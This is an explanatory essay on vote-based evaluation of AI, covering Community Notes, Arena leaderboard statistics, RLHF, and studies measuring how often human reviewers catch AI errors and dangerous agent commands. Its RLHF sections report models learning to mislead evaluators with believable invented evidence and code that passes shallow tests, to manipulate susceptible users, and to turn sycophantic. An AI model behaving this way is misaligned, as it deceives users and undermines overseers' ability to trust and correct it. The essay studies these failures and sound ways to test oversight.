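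Raters seem to like AI-written notes. Li and Bakker built their own AI writer and compared 1,614 of its notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. On a scale from 0 to 1, politically neutral raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher. The advantage was smaller among raters with stronger views, especially those on the right. But only 13% of the AI notes became Helpful, compared with 18% of the human notes. The AI writer could start only after enough users had flagged a post, so its notes usually came later and received fewer ratings, a median of 22 against 51. The algorithm pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero. When the researchers counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored higher. Comparing the two groups by final status would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion about which one raters preferred.

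R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, which covers all posts from September 2025 to March 2026, found the reverse in the raw figures, with 18.0% of AI notes becoming Helpful compared with 8.9% of human notes. Much of the difference probably arises because AI writers work from lists of posts that users have flagged, while people can write notes on any post, including ones that few raters will see.

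Ratings were already in short supply before AI began writing notes. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) found that the share of notes reaching Helpful had been broadly declining since May 2024. The number of people writing notes each month fell by 8.4% as the programme shrank in 2025, according to Indicator. DiResta reports that 88% of all notes are now in the category "Needs More Ratings", a share that has been fairly stable for three years. So human ratings haven't caught up with the notes, but the AI writers didn't create the gap, and so far they don't seem to have increased the share of notes that need more ratings.

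Part of the reason is that X's writer uses few ratings. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. One model selects posts where a note has a good chance of being rated Helpful, others write drafts, and several filters reject the drafts that raters would probably dislike. In June 2026 the system produced about 240,000 drafts and submitted about 40,000, of which about 3,600 were rated Helpful. Another model tracks incoming ratings and can delete a note after as few as three, so that raters don't spend more time on it. X's writer accounted for 52% of Helpful notes that month but only 22% of ratings, so it needed about a quarter as many ratings per Helpful note as other writers did. Across all writers, human and AI, the daily number of Helpful notes rose by 86% in the year after X let AI systems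 contribute.

Miller and colleagues don't say whether the total number of ratings grew, but they report that 54% of the undecided notes had fewer than ten ratings, which is in practice the minimum for becoming Helpful. Those notes are undecided because too few people have rated them, rather than because raters disagreed. X at least keeps them off the page until more people have rated them. A question-and-answer site shows a new answer immediately, and a reader can't tell from a score of zero whether the votes were split or nobody voted.

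X trained one of its writing models on what raters had found helpful in the past, and trained a filter to predict what they would find helpful. A high approval rate therefore reflects both the quality of the notes and how well the system has learned what raters approve of. To separate the two, someone would have to check a sample of the notes against the facts without looking at the ratings.

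## What happens when AI systems are ranked and trained on votes

X's note writer learned from past ratings what raters approve of. Chatbot developers do much the same on a larger scale. A person sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one, and developers use many such votes to rank and train models. In the training method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first trains a reward model to predict which answer people would pick, then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher with that model.

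Training on votes creates a loop, because the votes shape the next answers that people vote on. The answers become more correct if voters mostly prefer correct answers, but longer and more confident if voters prefer those qualities instead. A vote for a polished wrong answer on a question-and-answer site moves only that answer up the page, whereas the same vote in training slightly changes everything the model writes afterwards.

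### How Arena turns votes into scores

The best-known ranking based on votes is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor picks a winner or declares a tie before seeing the names. It began as an academic project and is now a company worth $1.7 billion, according to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*.

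Counting wins would be unfair to models that happened to face strong opponents, so Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each AI model a strength *s* and assumes that

P(A beats B) = *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B))

Suppose A wins 60 of 100 votes against B, and B wins 75 of 100 against C. The odds are 1.5 to 1 in the first pairing and 3 to 1 in the second. If C has a strength of 1, B has 3 and A has 4.5. A should then beat C in 4.5 / 5.5 of votes, or about 82%, even though nobody has compared them. Real votes are rarely this consistent, so Arena picks the strengths that make the whole record of votes most probable, counting a tie as half a win for each side.

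Arena publishes the strengths as points on the Elo scale from chess, where a lead of 400 points means 10 to 1 odds of winning. If C has 1,000 points, B has 1,191 and A has 1,261.

The calculation does not account for whether an answer is correct. If two models are right equally often, but one wins 55% of the votes between them because its answers look better, it ends up 35 points ahead, which is a large lead on the current board. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on Arena by the Chinese news site IT之家, gives these scores for 16 to 22 November. The last column follows from the Elo formula.

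| Place | Model | Score | Votes the leader should win against it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 1527 ± 10 | – |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 1520 ± 5 | 51% |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 1513 ± 9 | 52% |
| 4 | Muse Wonder (Meta) | 1511 ± 6 | 52% |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 1501 ± 4 | 54% |
| 30 | GLM 5.3 (Z.ai) | 1482 ± 5 | 56% |

The leader should lose 44% of its votes against the model in 30th place. Arena also publishes the range of ranks each model could hold if the scores fell elsewhere within their margins of error. By that rule, Gemini 4 Neon, in third place, could rank anywhere from first to tenth or lower.

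Claude Opus 4.6, which has been on the board since February, had 1,503 points that week, the same as Anthropic's much newer Claude Fable 5.2. On the web development board, Fable 5.2 came first and should win about 74% of its votes against the model in 30th place. Visitors to that board can see whether a page works, which may be why their votes separate the models better. Or perhaps the best models differ more at programming than at everyday questions, which most of them now answer well.

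### How far the votes can be trusted

Surge AI, which sells human evaluation to AI developers and so has a commercial interest in the question, reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one, the winning answer equated a 9-inch round cake pan with a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The rectangular pan has nearly twice the area (117 square inches against 64), and the losing answer pointed out the difference. Surge blames visitors who skim for two seconds, but gives no measurement of how long visitors spend reading.

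Choosing between two answers by coin toss would produce about 50% disagreement, so by Surge's standard these votes contained essentially no information. How far this applies to other votes depends on how Surge picked the 500 and how often two careful graders would have agreed with each other.

On open-ended questions, careful graders may hardly agree at all. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025) asked four computer science students to compare answers to questions such as how to improve the education system. The students had unlimited time and rated qualities such as reasoning and organisation separately. Their agreement scores ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Zhao and colleagues call such votes arbitrary but argue that they still carry some information, since they show that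 the two models are about equally good. Arbitrary votes also make careless voters hard to find, because random clicking looks much like unusual taste.

To test how careless voting affects rankings, researchers replaced 10% of the votes in a public Arena dataset with random ones. Of the three models they tracked, one rose five places in a ranking of 64, one fell five places, and the third did not move. All three ranked well below the top, and nobody knows the real share of careless votes.

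Dishonest voters have a stronger effect. When 10% of the votes were deliberately cast for a chosen model, all three models tested rose by at least four places. The names are hidden, but a developer can often recognise its own model's writing, and the researchers' detector did so at least 91% of the time. In October 2024, the researchers also got 100 automated votes past the live site's bot protection, making them all ties to avoid distorting the ranking. Arena added a filter for people with abnormal voting patterns in September 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. The filter should help against crude attacks and persistent random clickers, but less against somebody who votes honestly most of the time.

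The top ranking on a leaderboard can depend on very few votes, even when no voter is dishonest. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the winner. In an older Arena dataset, removing two of 57,477 votes swapped two versions of GPT-4 at the top. In both votes, a leading model had lost to one ranked below 40th. Removing less than 0.3% of votes changed the winner on every crowd-voted leaderboard they tested.

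The researchers deliberately chose the most damaging votes to remove, and losing two random votes would almost never change the ranking. The result mainly shows how close the top models were. Removing 17 of 109,892 games, chosen by the same method, changed the top team in a long record of professional basketball, but that isn't evidence that the games were badly refereed.

The ranking from MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully written questions with expert graders, was more stable. Changing its winner took 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. Expert grading may be part of the reason, but MT-bench also compared only six models, so the gaps between them may have been wider.

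### Picking the best of many versions

Developers can also raise their scores without any bad votes. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies tested many unreleased versions of a model on Arena and published the score of only one. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before its Llama 4 release in April 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the board.

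Every score is partly noise, so choosing the highest of many favours luck. To demonstrate this, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer who can pick the higher-scoring copy still gains from that noise.

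The dispute is about the size of the gain. In one simulation in the paper, the gain was about 100 points for ten versions. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily, and estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which would shrink as new votes came in.

Arena's figure looks close to what luck alone would produce. The best of 50 identical copies should score about 2.25 standard errors above their average. On the November board, a model with about 4,300 votes had a margin of ±10 points, or a standard error of about 5, so the gain would be about 11 points. But the scores were so close that 11 points would have lifted the tenth-place model to fourth.

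If the versions really differ, the gain doesn't shrink. The researchers also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, although those margins overlapped too. Arena considers this kind of selection good because it helps developers find their best model, but whether it does depends on what voters prefer. A developer who tests 27 versions on voters who like long answers will probably release one that writes long answers.

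Meta's entry for Llama 4 is the clearest case. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that the model on the board was a version customised "to optimize for human preference". Surge describes that version answering a question about the time with bullet points, bold text and emojis, without ever giving the time. The customised version had reached second place, but TechCrunch reported that the version Meta released to the public ranked 32nd when Arena added it.

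Arena has since tightened some of its rules. Since September 2025 it has marked the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after its release. Developers who offer a model on Arena before its public release must confirm in writing that it is identical to the public version, though they may still test several versions privately. *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena's current policy, says Arena gives developers conversation data from those tests to help them improve their models, so the ranking also supplies material for training.

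Singh and colleagues tried to measure how much training on Arena data helps a model. They trained a small model on mixtures of data, and as the share from Arena rose from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test of Arena-style questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. It showed little benefit on other tasks. Arena pointed out that an AI judged this test, not human voters. The experiment therefore doesn't show how far the model would have risen on the real leaderboard, but it does suggest that a model can get better at the questions Arena's visitors ask without improving much on other tasks.

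### Adjusting the scores for style

Arena's main response to complaints about polish is a statistical adjustment. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang) introduced it in August 2024. The adjustment adds four differences between the two answers to the Bradley–Terry calculation: their length and their numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. The calculation then estimates the effect of each difference on votes separately from the strength of each model. If longer answers tend to win whichever model writes them, the calculation attributes that advantage to length, and models that write long answers get lower scores.

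The length difference is divided by the combined length of both answers. An extra 20 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) therefore counts as a 2% difference between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but as a 33% difference between answers of 20 and 40.

Length had the largest effect, and the other three features had much smaller ones. After the adjustment, two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. These shifts show that style had influenced the ranking. It is harder to establish whether the new order is more accurate, because there is no record of which answers were correct.

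The adjustment can correct too much or too little. If an answer is longer because it explains its reasoning, the correction takes away credit that the model deserved. Li and colleagues acknowledged this and said they hoped to run randomised trials. The adjustment also covers only the features it measures, so it doesn't correct for votes won by an invented statistic in a short, plain paragraph. Arena later extended the method to emojis and emotional tone, with the same caveat about hidden causes. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes similar corrections on a rival leaderboard, including one for loading time.

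New biases keep turning up. In August 2025 Arena switched the adjustment off for its search board, where style affected votes differently. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through, found that these voters favoured the answer on the left, and corrected for that too. Some of its newer boards rely less on votes. The board for AI agents, which carry out tasks rather than just answer, also uses behaviour such as whether people download the file the agent made and whether they have to correct it.

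### Training a model to win approval

A ranking influences a model only through its developer, whereas RLHF changes the model directly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested how RLHF affects the people who check a model's answers. The models are old and small by today's standards, with 7 billion parameters each, but the experiment measured whether answers were correct as well as whether people approved of them, while votes alone measure only approval.

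One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages. The model chose between two possible answers and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The other task used APPS, a set of programming problems. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from before or after the training.

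For QuALITY, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on human verdicts about such arguments and one on Arena votes. For APPS, they had too few human verdicts to train on, so they imitated how evaluators checked programs. Evaluators in a pilot wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests.

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness hardly changed. Evaluators approved far more of the wrong answers:

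| Task | Source of the reward | Wrong answers approved before | After | Rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QuALITY | Verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 points |
| QuALITY | Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 points |
| APPS | Two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 points |

The paper's abstract gives the rises as 24.1% and 18.3%, which are percentage points. In relative terms, evaluators approved about 60% more wrong answers than before. The catch rate *d* in the formula for errors that get through fell from 59% to 35% on QuALITY (first row) and from 70% to 52% on APPS.

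The evaluators worked at least as hard on the trained model's answers. On APPS, they spent slightly longer on its programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But wrong programs from the original model typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while some from the trained model passed all the evaluator's tests and still failed on harder cases. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on tests instead of following the logic. On QuALITY, the original model's arguments sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which showed evaluators that something was wrong. The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more believable.

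When the researchers rewarded real correctness instead, the model got better at the task and its wrong answers misled people far less often. So the flawed reward probably caused the problem, rather than this kind of training in general.

The evaluators had three minutes, so they could search a QuALITY passage for evidence but couldn't read all of it. A passage has about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,750 words, which takes more than six minutes to read even at 600 words a minute. The result is therefore good evidence about hurried approval, but weaker evidence about what happens when an expert has several hours.

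Later work studied ratings from users instead of paid evaluators. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on positive ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. Spot checks on typical conversations would probably have missed the manipulation. Because other language models played the users, the study shows what training on ratings can teach a model but gives little evidence of how often this happens in a real product.

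### OpenAI's withdrawn update

A milder version of the problem reached the public on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear, and it encouraged some users' anger or impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believed that this and several other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and noted that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI published no experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

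OpenAI's checks before release failed. The automated tests gave good results, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went with the favourable numbers. A trial that measures whether users like a model can't be expected to detect when the model has become too good at pleasing them.

### When fewer rejections are bad news

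These results don't show that current models have become worse overall. Wen and colleagues' two small models hardly changed in accuracy, and OpenAI withdrew its update within days. Developers also train on rewards that don't depend on human approval, such as whether a program passes a thorough set of tests, and today's models solve problems that those of 2024 could not. But a model can become more accurate and more persuasive at the same time, and reviewers then have to catch wrong answers that are more convincing.

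This makes the number of rejected answers, the most obvious statistic in a review queue, ambiguous. Suppose reviewers read all of 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and catch 59% of the errors, the rate on QuALITY before training. They reject 59 wrong answers and let 41 through. After the supplier updates the model, they reject only 35. The model may now make only 59 mistakes, of which reviewers still catch 59% and let 24 through, or it may still make 100, with the catch rate down to 35% and 65 getting through. The operator needs a separate measurement of the catch rate to tell which has happened.

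## Measuring how many errors reviewers catch

An operator can measure the catch rate by adding answers it knows are wrong to the review queue and counting how many the reviewers reject.

Other fields already test their workers with planted cases whose answers are known. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) gives two American examples. The Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto the live X-ray images that airport screeners watch. Clinical laboratories must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside those of real patients, or face sanctions. Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to test the people who oversee their internal AI agents in the same way. Outside testers have planted failures to check some companies' automatic monitors, but no company has published a comparable test of its human reviewers.

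### Setting up the test

The procedure has six steps:

1. Collect wrong answers of the kinds the AI really produces, and have an expert confirm that each one is wrong.
2. Put them into the queue one at a time, in the same format as ordinary answers, and make sure that approving one has no effect.
3. Tell reviewers that tests take place, but not which items are planted.
4. Record whether the reviewer rejects the item, and whether the reason given matches the planted error.
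5. Do the same with answers that experts have confirmed are correct, to count false alarms.
6. Report both rates with their margins of error.

The second step is harder on a public site than in an approval queue, because a planted answer can mislead ordinary readers. The site could show the planted answer only to reviewers, or test reviewers on a copy of the page.

The best source of realistic errors is probably the operator's record of wrong answers that passed review and were discovered later. Invented errors need more checking. For *Tampered ML* (2026), a test of whether AI models can find flaws in machine-learning experiments, human validators compared the original design with the altered one and chose the sounder one before learning what the flaw was. They then judged whether the flaw was fair and consequential.

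Strict screening of planted errors can make the test too easy, though. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, planted 34 wrong scores in an AI's assessments of teaching videos, then dropped eight because experts had no clear consensus or because spotting the error took knowledge from outside the video. This is fair to the reviewers, but real errors often resemble the eight that were dropped. One video, on cell division, placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase. Nobody had planted that mistake, and all 12 experts accepted the explanation when they first scored the video.

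When people plant errors to test reviewers, they can easily forget to include omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through AI reviewers. Seven errors were missed by every system, and all seven were pieces of information he had deleted. Human reviewers may or may not share this weakness, but a test that only inserts mistakes can't reveal it.

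Each item should contain only one error. *Keep calm and carry on* describes an older experiment in which researchers put nine major errors into each of three medical papers and sent them to reviewers for the *BMJ*. On average, the reviewers reported between 2.6 and about 3 of the nine, or roughly 30%. But a reviewer who has found three serious flaws has good reason to stop reading and reject the paper, so the experiment may understate how often reviewers would catch an error if it were the only one.

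### What the results measure

The share of planted errors that reviewers reject in a live queue depends on both how often they open items and how often they catch the errors in them, because some reviewers will approve a planted error without looking at it. This share estimates *r* × *d* in the formula for errors that get through. Suppose reviewers reject 20 of 50 planted errors, and the logs show that they opened 40. Then *r* × *d* is 40%, while the catch rate *d* among the items they opened is 50%. An estimated 60% of errors therefore get past the queue, which could fall to 50% if reviewers opened everything.

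A catch rate also means little without the false-alarm rate, since a reviewer who rejects every second answer at random catches half the errors. If reviewers look at everything, the two rates together give a rough estimate of the AI's error rate, because

share of answers rejected = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × false-alarm rate

Suppose reviewers reject 12% of all answers, and that they catch 44% of the wrong ones and mistakenly reject 10% of the correct ones (the false-alarm rate). Then about 6% of the answers are wrong. If the false-alarm rate is really 8%, the estimate rises to 11%, and if it is 12%, the estimate falls to zero. An operator who estimates the share of wrong answers this way needs to know the false-alarm rate very precisely, which requires many more correct test items than most operators would think to include.

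### How many errors to plant

Small tests estimate the catch rate imprecisely. If reviewers catch 20 of 50 planted errors, the best estimate is 40%, but the 95% confidence range is about 28% to 54% (using Wilson's method). If they catch 200 of 500, the range narrows to about 36% to 44%.

Detecting a change in the share of errors caught takes even more planted errors. For an 80% chance of noticing a fall from 40% to 30%, an operator needs about 360 planted errors before the change and another 360 after it. If each takes ten minutes to review, that is 60 hours of reviewers' time in each period. Wen and colleagues found a larger fall, from 59% to 35%, on reading questions after they trained a model for approval. Detecting a fall of that size takes only about 70 planted errors in each period. An operator with a small queue can therefore expect to notice a large drop, but probably not a slow decline.

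These figures assume that every result is independent. But if ten reviewers see five planted errors each, a careless one may miss all five. If the results of the same reviewer have a correlation of 0.2, the 50 results carry only as much information as 28 independent ones, and the range for 20 catches widens to between 24% and 58%. The same problem arises when many reviewers see the same few errors, because some errors are much harder to catch than others. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) describes a planted-defect result about AI code review that did not hold after correcting for this kind of clustering.

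### A dangerous command among routine prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, traditionally asked users for permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of how well people handle these prompts. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

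Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. With a sample this large, sampling error leaves a range of only about 12% to 16%. The study doesn't separate testers who didn't read the prompt from those who read it but missed the danger, and these two problems call for different remedies. If 27% of testers read the prompt, the rate at which Glenski and colleagues' participants opened Reddit posts before voting, then about half of those who read it caught the danger. If every tester read it, about one in seven did.

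Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. One possible reason is that testers stopped paying close attention to what they approved, which Anthropic had already described as "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Another is that careless testers may have been more common among those who reached the fiftieth prompt, because people who click quickly get through more prompts.

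An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands and, as Willison noted, missed the other 11%. Anthropic published these numbers when it announced that the classifier would replace permission prompts by default for most of its subscribers, so a low human catch rate supported its case. The testers were also not working on their own code and had little to lose from a bad approval. But people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated, and the commands were not subtle. The true figure for ordinary users could be higher or lower. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems.

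The same announcement reports that, in ordinary use, people approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them click by reflex, but the approval rate alone can't show that. If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work. But people can reject a sound plan because they want something different, and few would have a preference about a routine command. Users probably reject plans more often than prompts both because they read plans more closely and because they find more to disagree about.

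Many commands run without anyone reading them. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts, and by June 2026 about half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands through automatically.

### When checking is part of the task

A permission prompt interrupts other work. In studies that made checking more central to the task, reviewers caught more errors, but often still fewer than half.

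Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed the supplied checks and included a comment explaining why. In the last two, it had a silent defect that broke one of the requirements but passed the checks. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome (39%).

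In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed an error (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. An operator therefore can't find the mistaken approvals by asking reviewers how sure they are.

Most participants who missed a defect had tried to check the code. In 65 of the 71 cases they went beyond the compulsory check, but in 23 of those the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to look over its own work. In 35 cases they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, and in five of those they didn't recognise what it meant. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up members' charges but ignored refunds. Testing it with a cancelled charge wouldn't reveal the defect, but testing it with a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

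Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code, so the gap overstates how much longer it takes to find an error.

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison, because its 86 programmers didn't have to repair anything. They judged AI-written assertions, which are lines of code that state what must be true of a program's output. On average, they took 123 seconds when they recognised a wrong assertion and 97 seconds when they accepted one. Recognising the error took about a quarter longer, compared with nearly twice as long in the other study.

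These programmers recognised 49% of the wrong assertions and rejected 26% of the correct ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. Adding a written explanation of what the assertion did was no help overall. Incomplete explanations made people more confident than having no explanation did, and less accurate than exact explanations did.

The experts in Dong and colleagues' study had scored each video themselves before they saw the AI's scores, an advantage that most reviewers lack. The researchers told them that the AI could be wrong, but not that some of its scores were planted. Each planted score differed from the AI's original by at least two points on a five-point scale. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted scores and with 10% of the scores that were about right. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors.

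The experts rarely revised their own scores. They changed 17% of ratings when the AI's score was sound and 21% when it was a planted error. The published rates imply that only about 4% of all ratings on planted errors moved towards the wrong score, even though the experts had failed to object to more than half of those errors. Judging the video first seems to have protected them from adopting the wrong scores. An ordinary approval step lacks this protection, because an answer passes unless someone objects.

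Calling some of the planted scores wrong was also a matter of judgement. The experts' first scores agreed only moderately with each other, and a single researcher, who had seen the AI's comments, decided which scores were right.

### An early test of ChatGPT's answers

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024) asked the free version of ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, 517 Stack Overflow questions and found incorrect information in 52% of its answers. They also showed 12 programmers pairs of answers, one from ChatGPT and one from a person, and the programmers preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time. In about 77% of those cases, the ChatGPT answer was wrong, but a high share was likely because five of the eight ChatGPT answers in the test were wrong.

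The programmers overlooked the misinformation in 39% of the wrong answers and caught it in the other 61%. Seven of the 12 said that thorough, readable explanations and logical-sounding reasoning had led them to believe a wrong answer.

The 52% figure is too old to be evidence about current models. The 61% figure describes readers rather than the model, so it may still hold, but only if today's wrong answers are about as easy to spot as those from 2023.

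### Why the catch rates differ

In the studies involving AI, reviewers caught between 14% and 61% of errors. The studies differ in almost every respect, including how often reviewers were shown an error. A dash means the study gives no comparable figure.

| Study | Share of items with an error | Errors caught | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | One prompt per session | 14% | – |
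| Dissanayake and colleagues | Two tasks in three, half of them silent | 39% of silent ones | – |
| Dong and colleagues | About 28% planted | 44% | 10% |
| Kaufman and colleagues | Half | 49% | 26% |
| Kabir and colleagues | Five in eight | 61% | – |

When a study reports false alarms as well as caught errors, the two rates show how much an approval should raise confidence that an item is correct. Dong and colleagues' experts accepted 90% of the sound scores and 56% of the planted wrong ones, so each approval multiplied the odds that a score was sound by about 1.6. For Kaufman and colleagues' programmers, the multiplier was about 1.45. Both are weak evidence, even though every reviewer was supposed to be checking. The programmers caught a slightly larger share of errors than the experts, but they were worse at distinguishing correct items from incorrect ones because they rejected a much larger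 share of the correct items.

Among the five studies, the catch rate was lowest where errors were rarest and highest where they were most common. Studies this different can't establish a pattern, but one is plausible because people who keep encountering errors have reason to look for more. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, the share of silent defects resolved rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants saw the results for their first three solutions. One participant said the results suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". Practice may also have contributed to the increase.

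The results after a visible failure fit the same pattern, though the samples are small. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. Those 11 results came from only six people. Even if all the results were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would overlap (31% to 69% and 2% to 38%).

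If reviewers look harder when they expect errors, laboratory studies overstate the share of errors they would catch in a queue where errors are rare. Pistillo and colleagues make a similar point about planted errors in general, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. An operator should therefore plant errors sparingly. Planting ten errors among 1,000 answers a week would hardly change what reviewers expect, but it would take five weeks to plant 50.

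**The kind of error.** Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study caught 9 of 12 defects (75%) in the refund task but only 1 of 12 (8%) in a timetable task, where the code wrongly merged back-to-back classes. The people, tool and stakes were the same in both tasks, yet the catch rates differed more than they did across all five studies. An average catch rate therefore depends heavily on which errors the researchers chose.

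The share of errors that reviewers catch can also change when the AI does. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), a study of face recognition, a stricter setting produced fewer false matches, but people found the remaining ones harder to detect. At the strictest setting, their detection rate fell by more than half. An operator who keeps testing reviewers with errors from last year's model may be measuring how well they catch mistakes the AI no longer makes.

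The evidence on whether expertise helps reviewers catch errors is mixed. In the coding-agent study, beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, but the groups had only six and seven people. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced group rated 20% of the images correctly and the most experienced 46%. When it was right, both groups rated about 80% correctly. However, Kaufman and colleagues found no effect of programming experience, and Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between knowing a topic and spotting wrong answers about it. Perhaps experience helps more when an error conflicts with something an expert has seen many times than when anyone would have to trace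 the logic step by step.

More time doesn't explain the higher catch rates. Participants in Kabir and colleagues' study got through about five questions with two answers each in 20 minutes, or roughly two minutes per answer, including rating it. They caught 61% of the wrong answers. People in the coding-agent study spent several times as long on each task and caught 39% of the silent defects, though a set of checks had already filtered out the easy ones.

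None of these studies varied the stakes. One participant in the coding-agent study said they checked less because the tasks felt unimportant. Real reviewers may well take more care when a bad approval has consequences for them, but these experiments can't show how many more errors reviewers would then catch.

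## Why reviewers check less as AI answers improve

Reviewers in Anthropic's test caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% later. Fatigue may explain some of the drop. But even a rested reviewer has less reason to check as an AI improves, because more of the checks find nothing.

### What a check is worth

A check pays for itself when

*e* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Here *e* is the AI's error rate and *d* is the reviewer's catch rate. *L* is the loss from an error that gets through, and *c* is the cost of the check, mostly the reviewer's time.

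Suppose a missed error costs $200, a check costs $5 and reviewers catch half of the errors. If 10% of answers are wrong, a check saves an average of 0.10 × 0.5 × $200 = $10. If 1% are wrong, it saves only $1. Checking breaks even at an error rate of 5%. At a 1% error rate, with the other figures unchanged, checking would save more than it costs only if a missed error cost more than $1,000 or a check cost less than $1.

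False alarms make checking even less attractive. If reviewers wrongly reject 10% of correct answers and each error costs $5 to sort out, these errors use up about 50 cents of the $1.

Reviewers seldom know the error rate, and their own experience can make it look too low. A reviewer who catches half of all errors and has found none in 50 answers can rule out only error rates above about 12%, with 95% confidence. The rate could still be 10%, which is high enough to make checking clearly worthwhile. Finding no errors in 50 answers probably feels like much stronger evidence of accuracy than it is.

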